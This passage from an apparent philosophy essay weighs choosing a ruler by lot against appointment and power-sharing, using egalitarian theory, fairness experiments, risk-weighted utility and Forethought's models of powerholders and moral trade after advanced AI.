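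None of this helps the case for choosing a ruler by lot, where everybody takes part and one person's win is everyone else's loss. Fleurbaey also describes criteria that respect unanimity more often, by giving fixed weights to the worst-off position, the next worst and so on. These criteria follow people's expectations as long as luck cannot change who is better off than whom, but in a draw for power, luck decides who ends up better off.

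### Choosing before or after the uncertainty ends

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, shows that the timing of a decision matters to egalitarians in a way it does not to utilitarians. He studies rules that pick one distribution of utility from each set of possible distributions. A group that does not know which set it will face can either plan for every case now or wait until it knows.

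Suppose a coin toss decides what the group can do. On heads, it can give Ana 100 and Ben nothing, or give them 40 each. On tails, it can give Ben 100 and Ana nothing, or give them 40 each. An egalitarian who decides after the toss will choose 40 each either way. One who equalises expectations before the toss will plan to give 100 to Ana on heads and to Ben on tails, so that each expects 50. A utilitarian will choose the 100 whether deciding before or after the toss.

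Myerson's first theorem concerns rules that give people the same expected utilities whether the group plans ahead or waits. If such a rule also never chooses an option when another would be better for everyone, it must be utilitarian. His second theorem weakens the timing condition, requiring only that nobody loses when the group plans ahead, but adds that removing unchosen options must not change the group's choice. The rule must then be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

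Ex ante egalitarians therefore have to explain why they should keep to their plan after the coin has landed. If it lands on heads, Ana expects 100 and Ben expects nothing, and a new toss would make their expectations equal again. Someone who cares about equal expectations seems to have a reason to keep tossing and never hand over the prize. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answer that a group should calculate expectations at one relevant time and take past tosses into account. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat, and she refuses the loser's request for another toss because he has had his chance.

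Fleurbaey's criterion does not create this temptation. A planner who uses it with square roots chooses 40 each both before and after the toss. If the prize is indivisible, a new toss leads to the same distribution with the names exchanged, so the planner has no reason to hold one.

### Counting a fair chance as part of the result

Someone who judges by results may still feel that the draw was fairer than an appointment. Fleurbaey allows for this by counting a fair chance as part of a person's well-being, as Broome proposed. Suppose equal treatment is worth 5 points to each person. The draw then leaves the winner with 105 and the losers with 5 each, and its equivalent rises from 11.1 to about 24. Naming Ana is still worth 11.1, and d is now worth 65. The bonus has a large effect because it goes to people who otherwise have nothing, so the ranking depends heavily on a number that is hard to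 measure.

In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey propose a more explicit method for choices that affect which people will exist. They combine each person's final well-being with their expected well-being, and want the combined values spread equally. If the two count equally in the draw for a ruler, the winner's combined value is about 67 and each loser's is about 17.

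Another method is to score each option by prospects and by results, then average the two scores. The table compares these methods, using square roots throughout.

| What the group judges | Named ruler | Drawn ruler | Compromise d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospects only | 11.1 | 33.3 | 60 |
| Results only | 11.1 | 11.1 | 60 |
| Average of those two scores | 11.1 | 22.2 | 60 |
| Each person's final and expected well-being combined | 11.1 | 29.6 | 60 |

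A group using any of the four methods would choose d when it is worth 60. If d were worth only 20, a group that judged by results alone would still choose it, but a group using any of the other three methods would prefer the draw.

Fleurbaey objects that averaging the two scores combines the drawbacks of both methods, and the table supports him. A drawn ruler gets a higher average than a named one, although the distribution is equally good whoever wins. If d were worth 25, it would have a higher average than the draw, even though all three people expected more from the draw. *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* finds that more criteria are possible once fair chances can count within an ex post approach, but egalitarians still have to weaken one of Harsanyi's premises.

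### Wanting both kinds of fairness

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found a similar conflict in the preferences of one person who cares about another. In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, they proved three impossibility results about coin tosses between two distributions of money.

The first two theorems concern fairness in chances. Suppose Ana would rather have $8 and leave Ben $5 than have $7 each. Now suppose these are the results only if a coin lands tails, and that on heads she gets $1,000 and Ben gets nothing. She may then prefer $7 each on tails, to make up for Ben's bad luck on heads. This sounds reasonable, but it violates the independence axiom, under which heads should make no difference because its results are the same whichever option she prefers on tails. The first theorem is that nobody can satisfy the axiom and also make this kind of sacrifice for someone else.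 The second is the same result for someone who takes more for herself on tails because heads is unfair to her.

The third result concerns fairness in results. Suppose Ana would rather that she and Ben both win or both lose than that only one of them wins. If Ben wins on tails, she therefore wants to win on tails too. Suppose also that her preferences between her own gambles do not depend on what Ben gets. She must then want to win on tails even when Ben wins on heads. But this means she prefers opposite luck to the same luck, which contradicts her original preference. The proof otherwise assumes only that her preferences are transitive and that it does not matter to her which side of the coin is which.

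A person who cares about both kinds of fairness must therefore let her attitude to her own risks depend on what happens to others, and must give up the independence axiom. Fudenberg and Levine show that caring about both is possible with a formula that averages a score for results and a score for expectations. They also point out that five leading economic models of fairness, if extended to lotteries in the usual way, leave out fairness in chances.

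### What people choose in experiments

In ordinary life people seem to care about both. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012) tested this in *Dictating the Risk* with 152 students at the University of Maryland. In each of six tasks, half of the students received 100 tokens apiece, worth $10 in total, and could give some to an anonymous partner who had no say. One of the six tasks counted for payment.

In the simplest task the tokens were money, and the students gave away 21 on average. In another task the tokens were chances of winning a single $10 prize, so one person would get everything and the other nothing. A student who cared only about results, and even slightly preferred being ahead to being behind, should have kept every token. But 43 percent of the students gave some away, and the average gift was about 18 tokens. Sharing the chances could not make the result more equal, so these students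 must have cared about something besides results.

Chances alone do not explain their choices either. In two further tasks, the tokens the students kept were worth a certain amount of money, while the tokens they gave away gave their partner only a chance of a prize. Each token was worth as much to the partner on average as in the plainest task, but the average gift fell to between 15 and 16. Brock and colleagues conclude that people care about both chances and results. They acknowledge that the gifts may have been smaller because a partner who got nothing could not tell whether the giver had been mean or the draw unlucky.

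In *When Fair Isn't Fair* (2018), Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues examined whether people stand by a fair draw once they know part of the result. Their 702 participants divided lottery tickets between pairs of poor Kenyan families, one of which would receive $10. A computer had already assigned ten of the twenty tickets, often unequally, and the participant assigned the other ten. Most participants used their tickets to give the two families equal chances overall.

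Some participants then learned that the winning ticket was one of their own ten, though not which one, and were unexpectedly allowed to reassign them. In the main version of the experiment they changed 68 percent of their choices, usually to an even split of the ten. Across four versions, the most common pattern was to equalise the overall chances first and then split the remaining tickets equally, which happened in 44 percent of cases. People equalised the overall chances and kept to that division in only 17 percent of cases.

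The change can undo the original fairness. Suppose the computer gives its ten tickets to one family and a participant gives the other ten to a second family, so that each has a 50 percent chance. If the participant will split those ten equally between the families whenever the winning ticket turns out to be one of the ten, the first family's chance is really 75 percent, because it wins whenever one of the computer's tickets is drawn and half of the time otherwise.

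To find out whether people regarded this as a lapse, Andreoni and colleagues offered 72 participants the option of giving up the right to revise. People chose to give it up 41 percent of the time, chose to keep it 30 percent of the time, and otherwise did not mind. But those who had always switched from equal overall chances to an even split kept the right more than half of the time and gave it up only 17 percent of the time. Another 46 participants had to say in advance what they would do if one of their tickets won, and 57 percent of their plans were for an even split. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people differed, but that most commonly they followed a simple rule of treating the families equally at each stage. In a survey afterwards, no participant mentioned any tension between their first choices and their later ones.

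Those who switched were equalising chances again after learning something new, which is not quite judging by results in Fleurbaey's sense. By his criterion, every division of the tickets was equally good, because one family always received $10 and the other nothing. All the participants were bystanders dividing small sums, and people with power at stake might behave differently. If they followed the same rule, many who had supported a fair draw for a ruler would want to equalise chances again as soon as they knew who had won, and a ruler with lasting power could refuse.

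## How risk aversion counts against a single draw

A group that can never draw again has to live with whoever wins. The losers may complain that somebody else got the power, but the winner may also rule badly, and then the whole future suffers. A cautious group may want to avoid that risk even if a single ruler would do as well on average as any other arrangement.

Suppose each person is equally likely to rule well or badly, nobody can tell in advance who would do which, and one person's character gives no clue to another's. The future is worth 100 if good rulers have all the power and 0 if bad rulers have it. Suppose also that its value is proportional to the share of power in good hands, so that half of the power produces half of the value. (If the first half did more good than the second, splitting power would help for a reason that has nothing to do with attitudes to risk.)

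Suppose a ruler drawn by lot has a 50 percent chance of producing a result worth 100 and a 50 percent chance of producing one worth 0. If two rulers drawn independently split control equally, there is a 25 percent chance of 100, a 50 percent chance of 50 and a 25 percent chance of 0. The expected value is 50 either way, and it would still be 50 with a thousand rulers. Anyone who prefers two rulers to one must therefore care about how spread out the possible results are.

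### Two ways to model caution

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities already include people's risk aversion. To study risk aversion separately, we need numbers that measure only how good each outcome is. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* describes two ways to add risk aversion to such numbers.

The first is to apply a curved function to the total value, so that each extra unit counts for less than the one before. With square roots, one ruler scores the average of √100 and √0, which is 5. A guaranteed value of 25 also scores 5, so one ruler is only as good as a guaranteed 25. Two rulers are as good as a guaranteed value of about 36.4.

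This method wrongly treats caution as a belief that extra value matters less and less. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has seen. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Choosing the 49 seems reasonable, but we can explain that choice with a curved function only by assuming, falsely, that her hundredth bird would please her less than her first.

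The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, but gives less weight to the chance of doing better. If the outcomes are worth u₁, u₂, …, uₘ, from worst to best, and pⱼ is the probability of getting at least uⱼ, the formula is

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₘ)(uₘ − uₘ₋₁).

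The risk function r turns each probability into a weight. It never falls as the probability rises, and it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A common choice for a cautious person is r(p) = p², which gives a 50 percent chance of doing better a weight of only 25 percent. A gamble is then worth what someone would get on average by playing it twice and keeping the worse result.

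With this risk function, one ruler is worth 0 + (½)² × 100 = 25. Two rulers have a 75 percent chance of producing at least 50 and a 25 percent chance of producing 100, so they are worth 0 + (¾)² × 50 + (¼)² × 50 = 31.25.

| Rulers sharing power equally | Expected value | Value with a square root of the total | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 36.4 | 31.25 |
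| 10 | 50 | 48.6 | 41.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.9 | 47.2 |

Both methods give values close to 50 when there are very many rulers, because the share of good ones will almost certainly be close to half. But they disagree when much of what matters is safe from any ruler. Suppose this safe portion is worth 10,000 units. The square root curve is nearly straight at that level, so one ruler adds about 49.9 units and the case for splitting power almost disappears. By Buchak's formula, one ruler still adds only 25.

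A pair of choices described by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953 also separates the two methods. Many people would take $1 million for certain over an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people would often take a 10 percent chance of $5 million over an 11 percent chance of $1 million. No curved function allows both preferences. The second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both options, and under the independence axiom this should make no difference.

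Buchak's formula allows both. With r(p) = p², lowering a probability from 100 to 99 percent reduces its weight by about 2 percentage points, while lowering it from 11 to 10 percent reduces its weight by about 0.2. Buchak therefore has to give up the independence axiom, as Diamond does, though her reason concerns risk rather than fairness.

It is hard to say how much caution is reasonable. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that people may care five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half, but not much more. At that limit, a single ruler is worth about 17. With Pettigrew's milder function, r(p) = p^1.5, a single ruler is worth about 35.

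### A named ruler is just as risky

If nobody can tell who would rule well, naming Ana is as much of a gamble as drawing a name from a hat, and both are worth 25 with r(p) = p², so this calculation does not count against the lot itself. The formula also cannot favour the draw when a planner applies it to society as a whole. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that it then supports Harsanyi's position on the coin toss, so Diamond's supporters cannot use it in this way unless they count a fair chance as part of the result.

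Risk aversion does favour an appointment when the group knows more about one candidate. Suppose everyone is sure that Ana's rule would be worth 30, because she is well-meaning but not very capable. A ruler chosen by lot would be worth 50 on average, but a group with r(p) = p² should appoint Ana. A group with Pettigrew's milder function should hold the draw.

Splitting power helps only if the rulers are unlikely to fail together. Stefánsson argues in *Longtermism and social risk-taking* that, likewise, several risky policy reforms are safer together than separately only if they do not all depend on the same thing going right. If absolute power corrupted everyone or no one, two rulers would always be both good or both bad, and their value would fall from 31.25 to 25. If their characters were equally likely to be perfectly correlated or independent, their value would be about 26.6.

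The opposite case, with two rival camps, is more encouraging. If everyone knew that one camp would rule well and the other badly, but not which, drawing one ruler from each would guarantee 50. A cautious group would prefer this to drawing two names from the whole population.

### When the candidates dislike risk too

Ana, Ben and Cara may also dislike risks to themselves. Suppose each gets 100 from ruling and nothing if someone else rules, and each has the risk function r(p) = p². A one in three chance of ruling is then worth a ninth of 100, or 11.1, to each of them. The draw is worth 33.3 to the three of them together, whereas naming Ana is worth 100.

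In a group of n people, a one-in-n chance is worth 1/n² of the prize to each of them, so the total value of a fair draw is 1/n of the value of naming a ruler outright. For a planner who follows Harsanyi in adding up people's prospects, but measures those prospects by Buchak's formula, the draw goes from being as good as the appointment to being much worse, because Ana loses 88.9 from the uncertainty while Ben and Cara together gain only 22.2.

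As with the kidney patients, a planner who dislikes inequality more than the candidates dislike risk would still prefer the draw. With square roots, both options come to 11.1 per person, so the planner is indifferent. Buchak's own argument for equality is that people who did not know their position in society should choose its arrangements as cautiously as is reasonable. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a planner who does not know the candidates' attitudes must assume they are equally cautious, so the planner's caution and the candidates' caution cancel out, leaving a similar tie.

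The draw does better if chances, like most goods, are worth less to people the more they already have. Bradley and Stefánsson's preferred theory allows for this attitude. A utilitarian can then agree with Diamond. The table compares the totals, using one simple function for each attitude.

| Value of a chance p of ruling, as a share of the prize | One-in-three chance | Total for three people | Total if the group names Ana |
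|---|---|---|---|
| p² | 11.1 | 33.3 | 100 |
| p | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| √p | 57.7 | 173 | 100 |

Many people would rather bet on a coin they know is fair than on one that may have two heads or two tails. Bradley and Stefánsson take this preference as support for the view that chances have diminishing value. If the first half of a chance is worth more than the second, a certain 50 percent chance is better than an even gamble between a 100 percent chance and no chance.

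This is some evidence about how people bet, but weaker evidence about what is good for them. Bradley and Stefánsson go further, holding that having a chance is good for a person whether or not they want it. The square root function can give strange results in large groups. With a million candidates, their chances would together be worth a thousand times as much as actually ruling. Bradley and Stefánsson are not committed to that function, but anyone who uses their theory to defend a draw among millions needs to say how quickly the value of a chance falls as the probability shrinks.

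Another possibility is that people overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, as many do in experiments. A planner who weighed chances this way might not toss a coin between two patients but might hold a lottery among three. In a large population everyone's chance of ruling is tiny, so the planner would favour a draw. Bradley and Stefánsson note, however, that researchers generally use this pattern to describe people's choices, not as a standard of rationality.

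People also value the same chance differently. If it is worth more to a bold person than to an anxious one, a utilitarian should give the bold person better odds. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this but mention two practical reasons to keep the odds equal: a planner rarely knows how people feel about risk, and rewarding boldness would encourage people to become less cautious. Both reasons are stronger in a draw for power. Candidates could improve their odds by pretending to be bold, which would remove the draw's main advantage, and a group worried about reckless rulers has little reason to favour people who enjoy taking risks.

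### Whose caution should count

The person who organises the draw may be willing to risk the whole future on one name, but other people will have to live with the result. Buchak argues that when we choose for another person, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave some pain in either case. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

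Because we can't ask future people how they feel about risk, Buchak argues in *Weighing the risks of climate change* that climate policy should give more weight to the worse possible consequences, though still some to the better ones. The same argument would apply to a draw for a lasting ruler, since most of the people affected are not yet alive. If the planner is as cautious as is reasonable, they should prefer any arrangement sure to be worth more than 17 to a single ruler with an expected value of 50.

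Pettigrew thinks this is too strict. If there is only a one in a million chance that someone would reject a risk, he sees nothing wrong with taking it for them. He also thinks the principle should apply only when somebody might be harmed, so it wouldn't cover a choice between a very good holiday and one that might be good or wonderful. But he agrees that cautious people should have extra influence. He imagines a climber who is roped to seven others and must decide whether to go on to the summit or turn back. Five of the eight would accept the risk of serious injury from going on and three would not, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

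For groups, he suggests averaging everyone's risk functions, with more weight given to those of more cautious people. Suppose Ana is neutral about risk, while Ben and Cara have r(p) = p². If all three count equally, a single ruler with an even chance of producing 100 or 0 is worth 33.3. If Ben and Cara each count twice as much as Ana, that ruler is worth 30.

Even moderate caution can have drastic consequences. In Pettigrew's model of the long-term future, a long happy future has a chance of one in 100,000. A long miserable one, in which most people suffer terribly, perhaps as the slaves of a small oligarchy, has a chance of one in ten million and is as bad as the happy future is good. With r(p) = p^1.5, the happy future gets a weight of about 0.3 in ten million and the miserable one about 1.5 in ten million. With these weights, hastening a peaceful end to humanity ranks above trying to prevent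 extinction. Pettigrew does not endorse this conclusion, but presents it as a problem for people who want to do the most good in the long run by adding up total happiness.

Risk aversion also creates a problem for critics of a single ruler. Suppose good rule is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and bad rule is worth −50 because people would be better off never having lived. If good and bad rule are equally likely, a single ruler has an expected value of 25, but with r(p) = p² the value is −50 + ¼ × 150 = −12.5. Someone who rejects a single ruler by this formula must therefore also prefer extinction to a single ruler, which many people will take as a reason to doubt the formula.

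Mogensen's main objection is that Pettigrew's procedure uses people's attitudes to risk but can still choose an option they would all reject. Pettigrew adds up everyone's well-being in each possible outcome and then applies the group's risk function to the totals. Suppose the compromise d is worth only 20 to each of Ana, Ben and Cara, who all have r(p) = p². The total is 60 under the compromise and 100 under the draw, whoever wins. Since both totals are certain, Pettigrew's planner will choose the draw, however cautious the group is. But the draw is worth only 11.1 to each person, so all three prefer the compromise. In Mogensen's own example, two people each prefer 5 for certain to a coin toss that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing.

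Pettigrew replies that anyone who wants the largest total should choose the option that is certain to produce it, whatever their theory of risk. Expected utility theory can also lead to choices that everyone affected opposes, for instance when people disagree about the probabilities. Mogensen accepts that a utilitarian may overrule everybody, but argues that one who does so cannot claim to be acting out of respect for those people's attitudes to risk.

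The alternative is to work out what each option is worth to each person first, and then combine the values. This respects people's caution, but Mogensen shows that it conflicts with judging options by their results. His example, adapted from the philosopher Jacob Nebel, gives Ana one of Allais's choices and Ben the other. The group draws one of a hundred tickets.

| Ticket | Option E | Option F |
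|---|---|---|
| 1 to 89 | Ana $1 million, Ben nothing | Ana $1 million, Ben nothing |
| 90 to 99 | Ana $5 million, Ben $1 million | Ana $1 million, Ben $5 million |
| 100 | Ana nothing, Ben $1 million | Ana $1 million, Ben nothing |

If both have the preferences that Allais described, Ana prefers F because it gives her $1 million for certain, and Ben prefers F because it gives him a 10 percent chance of $5 million. But whichever ticket comes up, E and F lead to the same distribution except that the names may be swapped, so an impartial planner who cares only about results must be indifferent between them. Mogensen concludes that deferring to people's caution belongs in a moral theory based on justifying decisions to each person. An ex post egalitarian such as Fleurbaey would need some other reason to be cautious.

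Future people create a further difficulty, because who rules will affect who is born. If Cara's great-grandchild will exist only if Cara wins, it is not obvious how good the draw is for that child. Mogensen rejects the suggestion that people who never exist have a well-being of zero. A planner could consider only those who are certain to exist, but would then leave out almost everyone in the distant future.

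Another option is to evaluate each possible population separately and then apply the risk function to the results. Mogensen describes a case with three equally likely outcomes where this goes wrong. Adding one person with a life worth living to one outcome, and changing nothing else, lowers the value of the gamble from about 6.7 to about 4.6. The extra person makes two outcomes contain the same population, so the planner has to combine them and discounts for risk twice.

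In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to Mogensen, Pettigrew still holds that we should use the attitudes to risk of the people we affect, at least when they share one attitude and we know what it is. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute that other people's attitudes to risk need to count at all. They add that the case for counting them is weaker for future people because of the non-identity problem, which is that people who owe their existence to a decision can hardly complain that a different one would have been better for them.

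The objections mostly don't apply to the risk aversion of people alive today, because those people exist whoever wins. Ana, Ben and Cara can reasonably ask a planner to take their dislike of risk into account. For later generations, a planner who wants to avoid a single ruler needs a different argument, such as that terrible futures deserve extra weight whatever anyone's attitude to them would be.

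### A gamble taken only once

A common argument against risk aversion is that life contains many gambles, and good and bad luck tend to even out. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 percent chance of curing 101 people. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² will choose the certain cure if they face the choice once. But if they face it 11 times or more, taking the gamble every time is better by the same formula.

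The same thing happens with rulers. Suppose a society can either have a future worth 40 for certain or draw a single ruler, who is worth 50 on average but 25 after adjusting for risk. A planner with the risk function r(p) = p² will choose the 40. But if eight separate societies faced this choice and the planner cared about the total, the planner would prefer that all eight draw, because their average result would be worth slightly more than 40 even after the adjustment.

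Wilkinson proves that with enough repetitions, Buchak's formula and most curved functions favour whichever option has the higher expected value. But he also shows that risk aversion can still affect the choice in several kinds of cases, and a draw for a lasting ruler belongs to most of them. If the options have equal expected value, as one ruler and two rulers do in the first example, a cautious person will prefer the safer one however often the choice is repeated. The number of repetitions needed also grows with the stakes and with the person's caution. With r(p) = p⁴, the choice between the two cures has to come up 55 times before the gamble is better.

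The argument also assumes that people judge each decision as part of a plan for the whole series, and keep to it. If they consider only what is still to come, they will judge the last decision by itself. A group that hands over permanent power is making its last decision of this kind, so no later one can make up for a bad result.

Stefánsson gives a second argument for taking risks, which applies even to a one-off choice. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of losing 1 unit of well-being or gaining 2. With r(p) = p², the gamble on its own is worth −1 + ¼ × 3 = −0.25, so a cautious planner will turn it down. But the planner in Stefánsson's example is already uncertain about the future, expecting society's total well-being to be about 100 but thinking it could be anywhere from −5 to 205. Adding the gamble to this larger uncertainty raises the value of the future from about 62.0 to 62.3,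 so the planner should accept it.

This works because the gamble is small compared with everything else that might happen. A lasting ruler would control most of what happens, so there would be little other uncertainty to make the gamble small by comparison. Stefánsson excludes catastrophic risks from both arguments for this reason. If losing one gamble prevents a society from taking or enjoying later ones, a planner who expects those later gambles to go well should be more cautious. People who think their society would do well without a lasting ruler therefore have the most to lose from the draw, while those who otherwise expect a disaster may reasonably risk it.

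He also assumes that society can stop an experiment if it turns out badly. He cites Sweden as a warning. It began letting private companies run publicly funded schools in the 1990s. Most experts now seem to think the results are harmful overall, but the companies that profit from the system have lobbied to keep it, and attempts to limit their dividends have mostly failed. A lasting ruler would have far more power than a school company to keep a failed experiment going.

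Shorter terms would restore some of the safety of repeated gambles. If the group drew a new ruler every year for a hundred years, and each year mattered equally, the hundred rulers would together be worth about 47 with r(p) = p², compared with 25 for one ruler who ruled the whole time. But this works only if every ruler, including the bad ones, gives up power at the end of the year.

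## How the number of rulers changes the value of the future

Several rulers can also hold power at the same time, so nobody has to wait for one to leave. Sharing power appealed to a cautious group but did not raise the expected value, assuming that half of the power does half of the good. If the first half does more or less good than the second, the number of rulers matters even to people who don't mind risk.

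### Drawing one ruler or dividing control

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara can either draw lots for control of all resources or take a third each. Let U(s) be the value to a person of controlling a share s of all resources, with U(0) = 0 and U(1) = 1, and suppose nobody cares what the others do with theirs. The draw is worth U(1)/3 to each person, and equal division is worth U(1/3).

| Value of a share s | Draw | Equal division |
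|---|---|---|
| √s | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| s | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| s² | 0.33 | 0.11 |

If value is proportional to the share of resources, the draw and equal division are equally good. If value is the square root of the share, division is much better, and its advantage grows with the size of the group. For a hundred people, the draw is worth 0.01 to each person and division is worth 0.1. The curve describes what resources can do for someone, not how they feel about gambling. If Ana mainly wants the people she loves to live well on a pleasant planet, a third of the world's resources will give her nearly all of that.

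With square roots, division is also almost as good as the compromise d, which was worth 60 out of 100. Division in effect turns each person's chance of ruling under random dictatorship into a share, and nobody has a reason to lie because each person uses their own share. Ana, Ben and Cara can divide land or galaxies, but not a decision such as whether to release a technology that would affect all three.

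The draw is better than division when value depends on putting nearly all resources to one use. In an extreme case where a project is worthless with less than 90 percent of the resources, the draw is still worth 0.33 and division is worth nothing. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, thinks moral views on which value rises faster than resources are very implausible.

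Someone might more plausibly favour the draw because they want a future close to the best possible one, not just a high expected value. If value is proportional to resources, Ana can get 90 percent of the possible value only if 90 percent of the resources go to the right use. The draw gives her a one in three chance of this, while division gives her none unless the others agree to help. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most plausible moral views are "fussy" about what counts as a near-best future. People who hold such views and care only about their chance of reaching that level may want to concentrate power, even though the draw and division have the same expected value.

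### A few people with the best values

Ana, Ben and Cara each judged the future by their own values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* instead asks how many people should hold power, judging by the one set of values that its author would endorse after reflection. By those values, twice the resources used well are worth twice as much. The model, which Forethought credits to the philosopher Will MacAskill, has three kinds of powerholder:

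- Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. (The name is a Buddhist term for someone devoted to helping others reach enlightenment.)
- Rivals want just as much of the universe for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- Easygoers want something limited, such as a happy human civilisation in the Milky Way, and care little about the rest.

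After a rapid advance in AI, an auction allocates the resources of space. The easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies but leave the distant ones cheap, so the bodhisattvas and rivals split the distant ones. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, with equal resources on average, the future achieves B/(R + B) of its possible value. If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, its value counts as roughly zero.

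Suppose there are N powerholders, and each is independently a bodhisattva with probability p, a rival with probability q, and otherwise an easygoer. The expected value follows in three steps.

1. The chance that all N are easygoers is (1 − p − q)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival is 1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ.
2. Anyone who is not an easygoer is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q). However many such people there are, the expected share of bodhisattvas among them is therefore p/(p + q).
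3. Multiplying the two gives

expected value = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ].

Forethought's main example sets both rates at 1 in 10,000.

| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 0.50 |

At first, each extra powerholder raises the chance that the group includes a bodhisattva. Once the group almost certainly includes somebody who wants the distant galaxies, adding more people keeps the average value at half the full value and only reduces the spread, because each new person is as likely to be a rival as a bodhisattva. With 10,000 powerholders, there is still a 37 percent chance of no bodhisattvas, which gives zero value, and a 23 percent chance of bodhisattvas with no rivals, which gives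 full value. With 100,000, about 20 people compete for the distant galaxies, and the bodhisattvas' share typically differs from one half by about 11 percentage points. With a million, the typical difference is less than 4 points.

The gain comes entirely from the easygoers' willingness to leave distant galaxies to others. If everyone insisted on using an equal share of the universe, the expected value would be p, or 0.0001, whether there was one ruler or a million. In the auction, a single bodhisattva among 9,999 easygoers gets most of the universe instead of a ten-thousandth of it. This is an extreme version of the square root case, in which the first small share of power held by bodhisattvas produces nearly all the value.

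Everyone in the Milky Way might be happy under a single easygoer, and by the easygoer's own standards the future would be almost perfect. The model still gives this future a value near zero because its standard counts distant galaxies in proportion to their resources. Forethought thinks the case for many rulers would probably be stronger if the right values had diminishing returns. That seems correct if few people hold those values, because even a small share of power would then achieve a lot, but not if most people already hold them.

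Nobody knows how rare bodhisattvas are. Forethought guesses that 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to doing good with most of their resources, that 10 to 50 percent of those people would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 percent of that smaller group start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these figures gives a range from 1 in 4 people to 1 in a million. If rivals are roughly as common as bodhisattvas, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds a similar amount of expected value until there are between 100,000 and a million powerholders.

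The result is very different if rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas. Suppose 1 person in 10 is a rival and 1 in 10,000 is a bodhisattva. The expected value levels off at about 0.001 as the number of rulers grows, and ten rulers achieve two-thirds of that. Having many rulers is still about ten times as good as having one, but almost all of the possible value is lost either way.

### What moral trade can do

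The auction works because people with different values can make deals that suit them all. In *Moral trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as an exchange after which both parties think the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering, both think the world has improved. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, argues that even opponents and supporters of abortion rights could both gain from well-designed commitments.

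MacAskill and Moorhouse consider trade the most likely way to reach a near-best future. They compare someone with unusual values to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but can buy most of the coins because few others want them as much. Groups may trade nearby resources for distant ones, or earlier use of resources for later use. Advanced AI could help them find such deals and write contracts that nobody can break.

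Two groups can sometimes use the same resources to get what each values. If one values only bliss and the other mainly values wisdom, they can create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. This is harder when each group wants resources arranged in one precise way and values the result in proportion to the amount used. Similar values do not necessarily help. Two people who want different gods worshipped may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

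Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that if two such groups each control half of the resources, even a shared project that satisfies both almost completely only doubles what each could achieve alone. By the same reasoning, Ana, Ben and Cara could at most triple the value of their thirds. Multiplying value a hundredfold would require one use of resources that was almost ideal by a hundred different standards.

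The auction therefore depends on easygoers remaining common, but they may not. Extremely rich people will have satisfied their limited wants and may turn to unlimited ones, such as collecting galaxies or building ever more shrines to themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that people with the right values would be about ten times as common among those with unlimited wants as in the whole population, which implies that about one person in ten would have unlimited wants. If most of those wants are incompatible with the bodhisattvas' plans, and bodhisattvas are 1 in 10,000, the expected value levels off near 0.001 instead of 0.5.

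Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless an animal lover handed over resources. The animal lover would be worse off for having met such a person, whether or not they gave in. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value if bad things count for more than good ones. Trade also will not protect unusual values if a majority can ban what it doesn't care for.

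### Goods that everyone values a little

People with unlimited wants may still value some of the same things. Paul Christiano uses the term "moral public good" for a good that many people value for moral reasons but nobody values enough to pay for alone. Examples today include reducing poverty in distant countries and protecting the environment.

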